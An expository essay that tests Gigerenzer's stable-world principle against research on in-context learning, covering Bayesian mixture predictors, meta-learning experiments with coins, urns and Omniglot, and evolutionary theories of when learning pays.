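# In-context learning and test-time adaptation as a learned response to nonstationarity

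## The stable-world principle and the argument from in-context learning

The stable-world principle, as the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer states it, is that complex algorithms do well where the world is stable and data are plentiful, while simple rules tend to do better where the world changes in unexpected ways. In-context learning is the ability of large language models and similar systems to improve at a task from examples in their input while their weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay fixed. It seems to offer a way around the principle, because if a system can work out its current situation from recent data, perhaps that situation need not stay the same.

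### The principle and the flu forecast behind it

Gigerenzer set out the principle in his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), excerpted in Behavioral Scientist as *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*. He writes that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data, and that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, with much data or little. His usual examples of stable problems are chess and Go. In Fractal's *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he describes a stable situation as one where tomorrow is likely to be the same as today and the day before.

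Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends. Google's engineers went through some 50 million search terms, tested 450 million candidate algorithms, and chose one that used 45 terms to estimate the share of doctor visits due to flu. It worked at first, but it missed the swine flu outbreak that began in March 2009 and peaked in October, because flu in its training data was high in winter and low in summer. The engineers responded by making the algorithm more complex, with about 160 terms. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised version overestimated the share of visits in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google shut it down in 2015. Gigerenzer attributes the failure partly to the virus, which keeps changing, and partly to the many people who searched for flu symptoms because they were curious about swine flu, not because they felt ill. More generally, he argues that a model fitted to a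 great deal of past data reproduces past patterns, including those that no longer hold.

He and three colleagues instead tried a one-line rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. Over the eight years for which Google made forecasts, this recency heuristic had a mean error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. (Forecasting zero visits every week would give an error of 1.8.) In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) reports the same comparison in relative terms, 9% error against 20%, and notes that the heuristic had the lower error in every year, so the swine flu episode alone does not explain the result.

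The result is striking, but it does not isolate the effect of complexity. As Gigerenzer describes them, Google's system took search terms as input, while the heuristic took the latest official count of the quantity it was forecasting. The two methods therefore differed in their inputs as well as their complexity. Almost any method could reduce an error that points in the same direction in 100 of 108 weeks if it had access to its own recent errors. Gigerenzer mentions hybrids of recency and Google's analytics, but faults them for their loss of transparency.

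Two later comparisons that he cites are fairer, because their complex models also used past flu counts. Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared recency with a neural network for time series, two regression models and a random forest (an average over many decision trees). None of the four beat recency one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. The other comparison covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. Exponential smoothing, which averages past values with weights that shrink as the values age, did best and was the only method that consistently beat recency. Together these results support a preference for recent data in an unstable world and, less clearly, a preference for simple methods.

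### Frugal heuristics and ecological rationality

The recency heuristic is a frugal heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) contrasts such rules with a view of the mind as nearly omniscient, knowing all the relevant probabilities. Gigerenzer uses the term ecological rationality for the idea that a rule is good or bad relative to an environment. For a coin with a fixed 70% chance of heads, guessing that the next toss will repeat the last one is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always guessing heads is right 70% of the time. For a process that produces heads and tails equally often in the long run but repeats its last outcome with probability 0.9, guessing a repeat is right 90% of the time, while guessing from the long-run frequency is right only 50% of the time.

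A reasoner still has to know which kind of environment they are in. In Gigerenzer's example, a parent must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting the child climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. The river still has fewer accidents after this one is counted, so Gigerenzer concludes that Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the data) gives the wrong advice. This conclusion seems too quick. Bayesian updating gives the wrong advice if the parent assumes a fixed accident rate, but a parent who updated after allowing for the chance of a crocodile moving in would keep the child out of the water.

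Gigerenzer would presumably answer that nobody can list all such possibilities beforehand. Following the economist Frank Knight and the statistician Leonard Savage, he separates risk, where all possible states of the world, their consequences and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where the list of states is incomplete or changes in unforeseen ways. Under uncertainty, he argues, no probability distribution over the states is meaningful, not even a subjective one. This claim is stronger than the observation that old data go stale, and an algorithm could cope with stale data without being able to cope with uncertainty in this sense.

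### Three kinds of change

"Unstable" therefore covers several situations that call for different remedies. Here, an environment is a process that generates data, such as a coin with a given bias. Meta-learning researchers, who train a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, call an environment a task.

- **Drift** is gradual change in the process. The coin wears down, and its chance of heads slides from 0.7 to 0.5 over a thousand tosses. Old tosses lose their value little by little, and a sensible predictor gives them less and less influence.
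- **An abrupt changepoint** is the moment at which one environment replaces another. Someone swaps the coin. Suppose the old coin gave 70 heads in 100 tosses and the new one has given 2 in 10. The average over all 110 tosses is about 0.65, the average since the swap is 0.2, and a predictor that notices the swap should discard the first hundred tosses outright. How readily it should suspect a swap depends on the hazard rate, the probability of a changepoint at any given step.
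- **An environment never met in training** need not involve any change while the data come in. The predictor has only ever seen coins, say, and now faces a machine that produces heads on every third toss. Forgetting old data does not help, because the right pattern may not be among those the predictor can recognise.

Real cases mix gradual and abrupt change. The flu virus drifts from season to season, but the 2009 outbreak was abrupt, and its timing didn't match any season in the 2003 to 2007 data that Google used to train its system.

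### What in-context learning is

Pretraining sets a language model's weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. When people later use the model, the weights normally stay frozen. The model's context is the text users have typed and the text it has produced so far. Language models are usually transformers, neural networks that relate each token in the context to the tokens before it.

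A few-shot prompt is a handful of worked examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "lemon → 5, cherry → 6, fig →". A capable model continues with 3, the number of letters in "fig". If the prompt is instead "lemon → yellow, cherry → red, fig →", the same model continues with a colour. The last item and the weights are the same in both cases, but the examples give different evidence about the task, and the model's computation uses that evidence. When accuracy rises as examples are added to the prompt and the weights stay fixed, the model is doing in-context learning.

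The knowledge that lemons are yellow came from in-weights learning, which stores what is learned in training in the weights, and not from the prompt. Nearly every answer from a language model draws on both sources, and they can conflict. For example, a long prompt might give letter counts for forty fruits and then, without notice, colours for the last three. A model that treated all forty-three examples alike would go on counting letters. To answer with a colour, it must in effect give the last three examples more influence than the first forty, using a procedure already present in its frozen weights.

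### Gigerenzer on language models

The book appeared the year ChatGPT came out, and a hostile pseudonymous reviewer on the blog Performative Bafflement complains that it mentions none of the GPT models. Gigerenzer has since applied the principle to language models without amending it. *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives* (Lewis, 2023) reports that he called deep networks calculating machines that can construct text but do not understand it as humans do, and that he advised against using complex algorithms for unstable problems such as predicting a virus. In *Psychological AI* he describes GPT-4 as estimating billions of parameters from online text, "basically counting what passages of words follow other passages". In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors from paint* (2025), an interview with LMU, his old university in Munich, he calls ChatGPT "a statistical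 machine".

The show notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* list translation and chess among the places where AI works, and quote him saying that AI does well "where tomorrow is like yesterday" and falters under uncertainty. The same theme appears in the subtitle of In Conversation with Nathalie Nahai's *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction* (April 2026), "The Limits of LLMs in an Unstable World". In *Risikokompetenz* (2026), a German-language interview, he again says that statistics suit calculable risks, while uncertainty also calls for intuition and heuristics.

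These remarks are about what a model stores. So is his description of a deep neural network as "basically a sophisticated version of a regression technique", in Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World* (2022). That is a fair description of a frozen network, which is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. But the input can be a whole data set followed by a question, and a fixed function from data sets to predictions is a learning algorithm. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, is also a fixed procedure, and it gives a new line for every new set of points.

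### The argument, premise by premise

Gigerenzer offers two ways of coping with an unstable world. One is to simplify the algorithm. The other, which he mentions to Lewis, is to make the world more predictable so that complex algorithms can handle it. In-context learning suggests another: train a complex model on so many environments that adapting to a new one becomes part of what it has learned. Spelled out, the argument runs:

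1. Predicting data from many environments rewards inferring which one is present.
2. Training finds such an inference procedure, including when to forget.
3. The procedure works in environments outside the training distribution.

Therefore a model with fixed weights can cope with an unstable world.

Premise 1 follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Suppose training mixes two coins equally, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A predictor that ignores earlier tosses is right half the time whatever it guesses, while one that has identified the coin is right 90% of the time. This advantage disappears if the environments hardly differ, or if each input alone identifies its environment, so that a stored answer is enough. Evidence against the premise would therefore be a realistic body of text on which a predictor loses little or nothing by ignoring the context's clues about which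 environment is present.

Rewarding inference does not guarantee that training will produce it, so premise 2 is an empirical matter. A model might memorise its training environments, or infer well until the coin changes and then fail. In the example with 110 tosses, one test is whether the forecast is still near 0.65 after the new coin's ten tosses or has moved most of the way to 0.2. Even if the model recovered quickly, it would count against the premise if it discounted old data at the same rate in calm and turbulent sequences, because forgetting makes forecasts less accurate when nothing has changed. The learned procedure need not be complicated, and could itself be a frugal heuristic.

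Without premise 3, the argument still shows that a fixed model can handle the kinds of drift and changepoints that its training contained. Even this weaker conclusion would challenge the view that Google Flu Trends is typical of complex algorithms. It would not cover uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense, where nobody has foreseen the new situation, and critics could object that meta-learning still assumes stability, only in the supply of environments instead of in the data. It would count against premise 3 if errors jumped as soon as a test environment fell outside the support of the task distribution (the set of environments that training could draw), if forecasts followed the nearest training environment instead of the data in the context, or if a simple rule such as recency beat the model in unfamiliar environments. Evidence for premise 3 is harder to get, at least for commercial language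 models, because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained, and a puzzle that looks new may closely resemble something in it.

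## How predicting many environments trains a learner

Premise 1 is that predicting data from many environments rewards inferring which one is present. Log loss, the standard measure for sequence models, makes this reward precise. If a predictor gives probability p to the next symbol, its loss on that symbol is −log₂ p bits. A forecast of 50% heads has a loss of 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 80% heads has a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails, so a more confident forecast lowers the average loss only when the confidence is justified. Losses add up along a sequence, and the total equals −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

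### The training loop

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, describe the training procedure as a loop:

1. Draw an environment τ at random from the task distribution ψ. In the simplest case this means taking a coin from a bag.
2. Generate a sequence x from that environment.
3. Let the network forecast every symbol of x from the symbols before it, and adjust its weights slightly to lower the log loss.

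The loop then starts again with a new draw and an empty context. It is essential that nobody tells the network which coin is in play. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the loss depends on the sequence, not on which environment produced it, so the network can lower its loss only by using past symbols. If the bag held a single coin, there would be nothing to infer, and the network could store the coin's bias in its weights.

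### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Someone who watches the loop without seeing the draws in step 1 sees only sequences. The probability that a given sequence x turns up is

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x),

where the sum runs over all environments τ, and τ(x) is the probability of x in environment τ. This ξ is the Bayesian mixture, and we can use it as a predictor. Now take any rival predictor ρ. On a sequence x, its loss exceeds that of ξ by log ξ(x) − log ρ(x). Averaged over the sequences that training produces, the excess is

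Σ ξ(x) log [ξ(x) / ρ(x)],

this time summing over sequences. The quantity is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ agree on every sequence. The proof is short. The natural logarithm of z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, so the sum is at least Σ [ξ(x) − ρ(x)], which cannot fall below zero because each predictor's probabilities add up to 1. The mixture is therefore the unique predictor with the lowest expected loss, and any other predictor pays a penalty equal to its divergence from the mixture.

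A mixture may sound like a dull average that never moves. Ortega and colleagues warn against this reading. To get a forecast for the next symbol, one divides the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the sequence so far, and the result is

ξ(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) τ(next | past).

Each environment τ gives its own forecast, weighted by P(τ | past), which is proportional to ψ(τ) times the probability τ assigned to the past. Environments that predicted badly therefore lose influence. The fixed distribution over whole sequences already contains this adaptation.

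"Best" here means best on average over ψ. If the coin has an 80% chance of heads, a predictor that forecasts 80% from the first toss will beat the mixture on that coin. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) restates the general result that no learning algorithm is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. Some assumption about which problems occur is therefore unavoidable, and in this loop ψ supplies it.

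### Two coins

Suppose the bag holds two equally likely coins, one with heads probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. Before any toss, the mixture forecasts heads with probability 0.5. Then two heads come up, which has probability 0.64 with the first coin and 0.04 with the second. The first coin now has probability 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. The forecast for the next toss rises to 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, without any change in the learner's weights.

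Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The mixture therefore needs to track only one number, heads minus tails, and two heads followed by two tails return the forecast to 0.5. Over a long sequence, a predictor that has identified the coin loses 0.72 bits per toss, against 1 bit for a predictor that always forecasts 50%. If the coins had biases of 0.55 and 0.45 instead, this advantage would shrink from 0.28 bits per toss to 0.007. Premise 1 is true in both cases, but in the second the advantage is so small that training might easily fail to exploit it.

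To test whether networks trained this way behave like the mixture, Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory state) on coins of unknown bias and examined its memory states. A Bayesian predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails for this problem, so it should be in the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads. The network's memory states, plotted in two dimensions, formed a lattice that closely resembled the theoretical one.

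In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran the two-coin example. They trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each followed the Bayesian predictor for its own bag at every bias tested. After twenty heads in a row, the ideal two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8, while the ideal any-coin predictor gives it 0.95. On the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the two-coin transformer's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the other transformer's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. In these networks, the weights encode which coins are in the bag, and the context identifies the coin being flipped.

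### Memory, and the two conditions for optimality

The mixture's forecast depends on the earlier symbols, so a model needs memory to match it. Genewein and colleagues call a model memoryless if its forecast at each position does not depend on the earlier symbols. They prove that if the correct forecasts for two of the environments stay apart on average, no memoryless model can approach the mixture's forecasts in every environment, however many parameters it has. In the coin example, the mixture's forecast tends towards 0.8 on sequences from one coin and towards 0.2 on sequences from the other, but a memoryless model makes the same forecast at a given position for both coins.

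The same argument applies to any model that sees only the last k symbols, though its approximation may be very good in practice. Ten tosses of the 0.8 coin show a majority of heads 97% of the time. A transformer can look up every earlier symbol in its context, while an LSTM has to compress the past into its memory state.

Memory is necessary but not sufficient. For a trained network to match the mixture, Genewein and colleagues require two further things:

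- **Realizability.** Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the mixture's forecasts.
- **Convergence.** Training must find that setting.

Binz and colleagues worry little about realizability, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees convergence, so they rely on the observation that trained networks often come close to the optimum. Genewein and colleagues found that small networks came close even on coins whose bias changes without notice.

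Training on many environments does not always produce a good learner, however. Feder and Urbanke found a failure in their hardest case, where each symbol is a label for a pair whose two parts follow separate random processes. The table that assigns labels to pairs changes with every sequence, so to predict well, a model has to work out afresh which labels belong together. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true environment. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's regret was 0.038 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training got down to 0.040. The smaller networks did not learn to use the hidden structure, although doing so would have lowered their loss as much as it did for the larger ones.

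### Hidden topics in text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that training on ordinary text is similar to training on flips of coins drawn from a bag, because a document usually keeps to one topic or format. Their example is the short biography, which tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has recognised the format from the first sentences will predict the later ones better. In their theory, each document has its own randomly drawn hidden concept, which corresponds to the coin. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each.

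A few-shot prompt is an unusual document by this standard. It might put "Albert Einstein was German" before "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", although biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still infer the concept behind such a prompt. The input and answer in each example both provide evidence about the concept, while each join between examples adds some misleading evidence. If the real evidence outweighs the misleading evidence for every wrong concept, the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit the model's top prediction is the best one possible. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one that could have generated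 a training document.

One test of the theory used a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. For both transformers and LSTMs, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. With a 50-word vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%, so in-context learning is not unique to transformers.

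The most informative runs for premise 1 are those that removed the structure from the training data. When all the training documents came from one concept, extra examples in the prompt did not improve accuracy. Training on random transitions also failed, even though that model had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The model needed documents that each stuck to one of several concepts, not just varied data. In-context learning also failed when prompts came from five concepts absent from training, which counts against premise 3 in this small setting.

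These results show that inferring the topic can improve prediction on text-like data, but not how much it lowers a model's loss on real text. Measuring that would require comparison with an ideal predictor for internet text, which no one can compute. Genewein and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to testing the account on real data. They also consider their version more general than that of Xie and colleagues, because it requires neither special separators between topics nor a model that becomes nearly certain of a single topic.

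### Least squares and gradient descent

Around 2022, a different description of in-context learning became popular, in which a transformer with fixed weights runs a small training procedure of its own as it processes the prompt. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts made of input–output pairs from a random linear function, and found that they predicted new outputs about as well as least squares. Others then asked how a frozen network could do this. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) credits Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues with showing that transformers can implement gradient-based learning. Engineers also use gradient descent to train the network itself, adjusting its parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the error.

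The Bayesian account describes what a well-trained network should compute, and gradient descent is one way of computing it, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. One example is a function y = wx plus noise, where both w and the noise come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After a single example with x = 1 and y = 2, least squares estimates w as 2. The Bayesian estimate is 1, because it also takes into account that w is usually near zero. Statisticians call this estimate ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values of w. Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, also gives 1 after one step. A network's behaviour alone will often not show whether it is using Bayesian inference, ridge regression or gradient descent.

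*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes an earlier proposal that connects Bayesian prediction with gradient descent. In the experiments behind that proposal, high-capacity transformers matched the Bayes-optimal predictor. The researchers suggested that low-capacity transformers approximate the same predictor by gradient descent, and that larger models get closer because they have room for more steps. This mechanism is a hypothesis, since matching predictions do not show how the models compute them.

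The accounts give different predictions when the training tasks have structure that ridge regression cannot use. Suppose w was always either −1 or 2 in training. After the example above, ridge regression still estimates w as 1, a value that never occurs. The Bayesian mixture gives 1.97, because the example makes 2 about ninety times as probable as −1.

### Recognising a task or learning one

The estimate of 1.97 comes from picking an item from a short list, which might not count as learning. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes in-context learning in language models similarly, as "locating" concepts that the model acquired in pretraining. The fruit prompts in the previous section fit this description, since a model already associates lemons with yellow and the examples only have to show that the answer should be a colour. Fitting a line whose slope the model has never encountered looks more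 like learning. The difference matters a lot for a model that has to cope with a changing world, because recognition can return only what is already on the list.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define both strategies exactly. In one of their settings, the model must predict the colour of the next ball from an urn, and each urn has its own mix of colours. The researchers choose a fixed number of urns at random and train the model only on those. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian mixture over these training urns. The generalising predictor is the Bayesian mixture over all the urns they could have chosen, which amounts to counting the colours seen so far and adding a small starting count for each.

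Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they generalised first and drifted towards memorising as training continued. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and in a classification task. The researchers then modelled each network as a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight that depends on how much better memorising fits the training data and how much more complex it is. With three free parameters fitted in each setting, this model closely predicted the networks' outputs, reaching a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression. So far it covers only sequences from the training tasks.

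Their result complicates the use of the mixture theorem. If the training set contains fifty urns, then ψ is a distribution over those fifty, and the theorem's unique optimum is the memorising predictor. A network that handles a fifty-first urn by counting is, strictly speaking, falling short of that optimum. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions: counting is simpler than storing fifty urns, so the network finds it earlier and may never leave it if the number of urns is large. Premise 1 follows from the theorem, then, but the ability to learn an environment that was absent from training does not. It depends on variety in the training data and, if this explanation is right, on a preference for simplicity that the log loss does not itself contain. (When every sequence gets a fresh urn, the two predictors coincide and the problem disappears.)

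In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) study the limits of recognition by asking how a prompt could change an ideal predictor for coins of any bias. A long enough run of tosses will make it behave like a specialist in the coin with bias 0.2. No run can make it an ideal predictor for a bag of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, because any informative run pushes it towards a single bias, while the ideal predictor for the bag must treat both as possible. In their experiments, adjusting the weights could succeed where prompting could not.

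Nobody has a list of the tasks that commercial language models were trained on. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) say that without precise definitions and measures, it remains difficult to judge how far these models' abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

### How well the Bayesian account fits trained models

For networks trained on a known mixture, recent evidence mostly favours the Bayesian account. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer and an ideal Bayesian predictor nearly disappeared after three or four examples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises work by Reuter and colleagues that compared transformers with a slow but accurate sampling method on harder statistical models. Suitably trained transformers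 often matched or approached that method on both real and synthetic data.

Feder and Urbanke also predicted a failure. They again trained transformers on paired symbols, this time with a fixed table of labels, and then shuffled the labels in the test sequences without any signal of the change. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training family cannot represent the shuffled process, so its regret should level off instead of falling to zero. In the harsher of two settings, the predicted floor was 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's regret was 2.30 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.31. This match is more telling than the earlier successes because many methods would predict familiar data well, but few would come so close to the Bayesian predictor's regret on unfamiliar data.

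The clearest contrary finding, from 2024 work reported in *AutoElicit* (2024), is that language models violate the martingale property. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information. Under it, a learner should not expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. In the two-coin example, the forecast after two heads is 0.765. A third head would raise it to 0.791 and a tail would lower it to 0.680, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.765. The researchers who found the violation concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian.

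Their conclusion holds for a learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. But a Bayesian who thinks someone may swap the coin would also fail the test, since after two heads she should expect her forecast to drift back towards 0.5. Real text changes topic, so a model trained on it should allow for change in its predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly write that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. With enough freedom over the assumptions, however, researchers can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. The account is informative only where they fix the assumptions beforehand, as Feder and Urbanke did. With a language model, they would have to guess the assumptions.

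## When training favours context over stored knowledge

A network can lower its loss by using the context or by storing answers in its weights, and premise 2 depends on which of the two it learns during training. Biologists have long studied a similar question about animals, which can inherit either a fixed response or the ability to learn one from experience.

### When learning evolves

According to the standard theory, which the biologist David Stephens set out in 1991, learning is an advantage when the environment differs between generations but stays predictable within a lifetime. Suppose an animal must choose between two fruits, one poisonous. If the same fruit is poisonous in 95% of generations, an inherited aversion to it is right 95% of the time. An animal that relies on early experience, and draws the right lesson 80% of the time, does worse. But if the poison moves at random between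 the fruits each generation, the inherited aversion is right only half the time, and the learner does better. The learner loses this advantage if early experience is uninformative, or if the poison moves so often within a lifetime that experience is soon out of date. Learning also uses energy and involves mistakes, so the theory predicts fixed responses in a constant world.

Simulations and experiments mostly agree. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated foragers with ten-node neural networks in worlds where the best food changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Learning was less likely to evolve in relatively constant worlds, but once it had evolved, the learning rate and the time spent learning depended surprisingly little on how often or how much the environment changed. In *Change and reliability in the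 evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), fruit flies evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two.

One experiment went against the simple theory. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. In some populations, the researchers made the wrong jelly bitter for three hours, then removed the bitterness and bred the next generation from eggs laid later on the right jelly. The right jelly was the same in every generation, so the flies could have evolved a fixed preference without relying on learning. These populations still evolved better learning. The researchers cite a model that explains this result, in which learning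 is useful even in a constant world as long as the inherited preference falls short of the best one.

### From generations to training sequences

In the analogy with transformers, a lifetime corresponds to one context, a generation to one training sequence (or, in some experiments, one training step), and evolution to weight updates. In the example of the bag of two coins from the previous section, the environment varies between lifetimes but stays constant within each one, so the theory predicts that training will favour learning from context.

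The word "nonstationarity" is slightly misleading here, because lifetimes can differ without anything changing over time. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* models organisms that disperse at birth into patches that are permanently safe or permanently dangerous, and each organism has to work out which kind it has landed in. Similarly, the bag of coins stays the same throughout training, and only the draw differs. In-context learning can therefore arise as a response to not knowing which environment is present, even if no environment ever changes. A model trained this way may not be able to handle a coin that someone swaps in mid-sequence.

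### Stability and cue reliability in two tasks

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested the analogy by varying environmental stability and cue reliability independently. Environmental stability is how consistent the correct answers are from one training step to the next. Cue reliability is how accurately the examples in the prompt reveal the current answers. The researchers trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps on two tasks, for a total of 819 runs.

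In the first task, the model sees ten points from a sine wave, A sin(x + φ), and has to predict its height at another x. Random noise on the ten heights makes the cue less reliable. Between training steps, the amplitude A and phase φ, written together as θ, change according to

θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θ̃ₜ,

where θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw. At α = 0 every step has an unrelated wave, and at α = 1 the wave never changes.

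The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of its 1,623 characters has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The model must classify an unlabelled image, the query, given a prompt with two labelled images, one of which shows the same character. It can copy the label from the matching image, or it can store the labels of all 1,623 characters and ignore the labelled images. Cue reliability, ρ, is the probability that a label in the prompt is correct, and ranges from 0.5 (useless) to 1. Each hidden label stays the same from one step to the next with probability γ, and stability is defined as α = 2γ − 1.

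On ordinary training prompts, both strategies can give the same answer. To tell them apart, Ku and colleagues tested the models on prompts whose examples came from a different wave, or a different set of labels, than the current training environment. They then measured the model's error against the answer that the prompt implied (E_context) and against the answer that was correct in training (E_weights). The preference for context is

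S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights).

If the prompt implies a height of 1, the training wave has a height of 0, and the model predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 against the prompt and 0.64 against the training wave, so S is 0.94. A score near 0 means that the model did not use the prompt.

In both tasks, the final preference for context fell steeply as stability approached 1. When stability was low, the models relied on context if the cues were reliable. In Omniglot, stability made little difference below about 0.95, and cue reliability mostly determined the strategy. With perfectly reliable cues, the Omniglot models preferred context even when the labels never changed.

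The threshold of 0.95 makes more sense in terms of training steps. At α = 0.95, each label has a 2.5% chance of flipping at every step, or about 1,250 flips per label over the run. Each step has 128 queries, so if these are spread evenly, a given character is the query about once every 13 steps. Gradient descent usually needs many repetitions to store an arbitrary label, and here the label often flips first. For this purpose, an environment is stable if it changes slowly relative to how fast the weights learn.

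The sine-wave result is harder to interpret because the update rule changes more than the speed of drift. Averaging old parameters with new ones pulls A and φ towards the middle of their ranges. In the long run, their standard deviation is √[(1 − α)/(1 + α)] times that of the fresh draws, or one third at α = 0.8 and 7% at α = 0.99. More stable training therefore also meant more similar waves, while the test prompts still came from the full range. A low score could mean that the model had stored an average wave, or that it had learned to use context only for waves close to that average. The Omniglot task gives cleaner evidence because its labels stay evenly split between 0 and 1 at every level of stability.

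The high-stability models matter most for the argument with Gigerenzer. For them, the test prompt is in effect an abrupt change after a long stable period, and its examples show the new answers. The Omniglot models still tended to give the old answers, unless the cues had been perfect in training. This is a small-scale example of the stable-world principle. By the standard of their training loss, the old answers were reasonable, because some prompt labels in training had been false, so when a prompt contradicted a stored label, the stored label was usually correct.

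### Shifts during training

The two tasks also differed in which strategy came first. With fixed labels (α = 1), Omniglot models began by copying from the prompt and gradually moved to stored labels. With sine waves at α = 0.8, models began with a stored approximation and later learned to use the prompt, especially when the prompt contained little noise.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. In Omniglot, copying a label from a matching image is simple for a transformer, whereas memorising 1,623 arbitrary labels takes many examples. For sine waves, storing one curve is easy and fitting a new curve to ten points is hard. They measured this difficulty by adding up the loss over a whole training run, in environments that strongly favoured one strategy or the other. The total was lower for copying in Omniglot and for storing with sine waves.

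Such a total shows little more than that the model learns one strategy faster. An experiment that directly changed how hard the strategies were to learn gives better evidence. The researchers reduced the Omniglot set from 1,623 characters to 100, with stability at 0.999 and cue reliability at 0.95. Models trained on the full set preferred context from early on. Those trained on 100 characters relied on stored labels at first, with a preference score below 0.2, and switched to context later.

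### Bursts, rare items and fading

Two earlier findings from the same line of work led to these experiments. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models learn in context when nobody designed their training for it. They suspected that the statistics of text were the cause. Words are bursty, meaning that they occur in clusters. A rare surname, for example, may appear thirty times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages. A few words are very common, while a great many are rare. The same word can also have different meanings in different places.

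They tested each property on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot images followed by a query. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight. The test for in-context learning used characters the model had never seen, with labels assigned afresh in each sequence. The model did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty, and when training used 1,600 characters instead of 100. It also did better when a character's label could change between training sequences but stayed the same within each one. In most of these experiments, better in-context learning came with worse in-weights learning.

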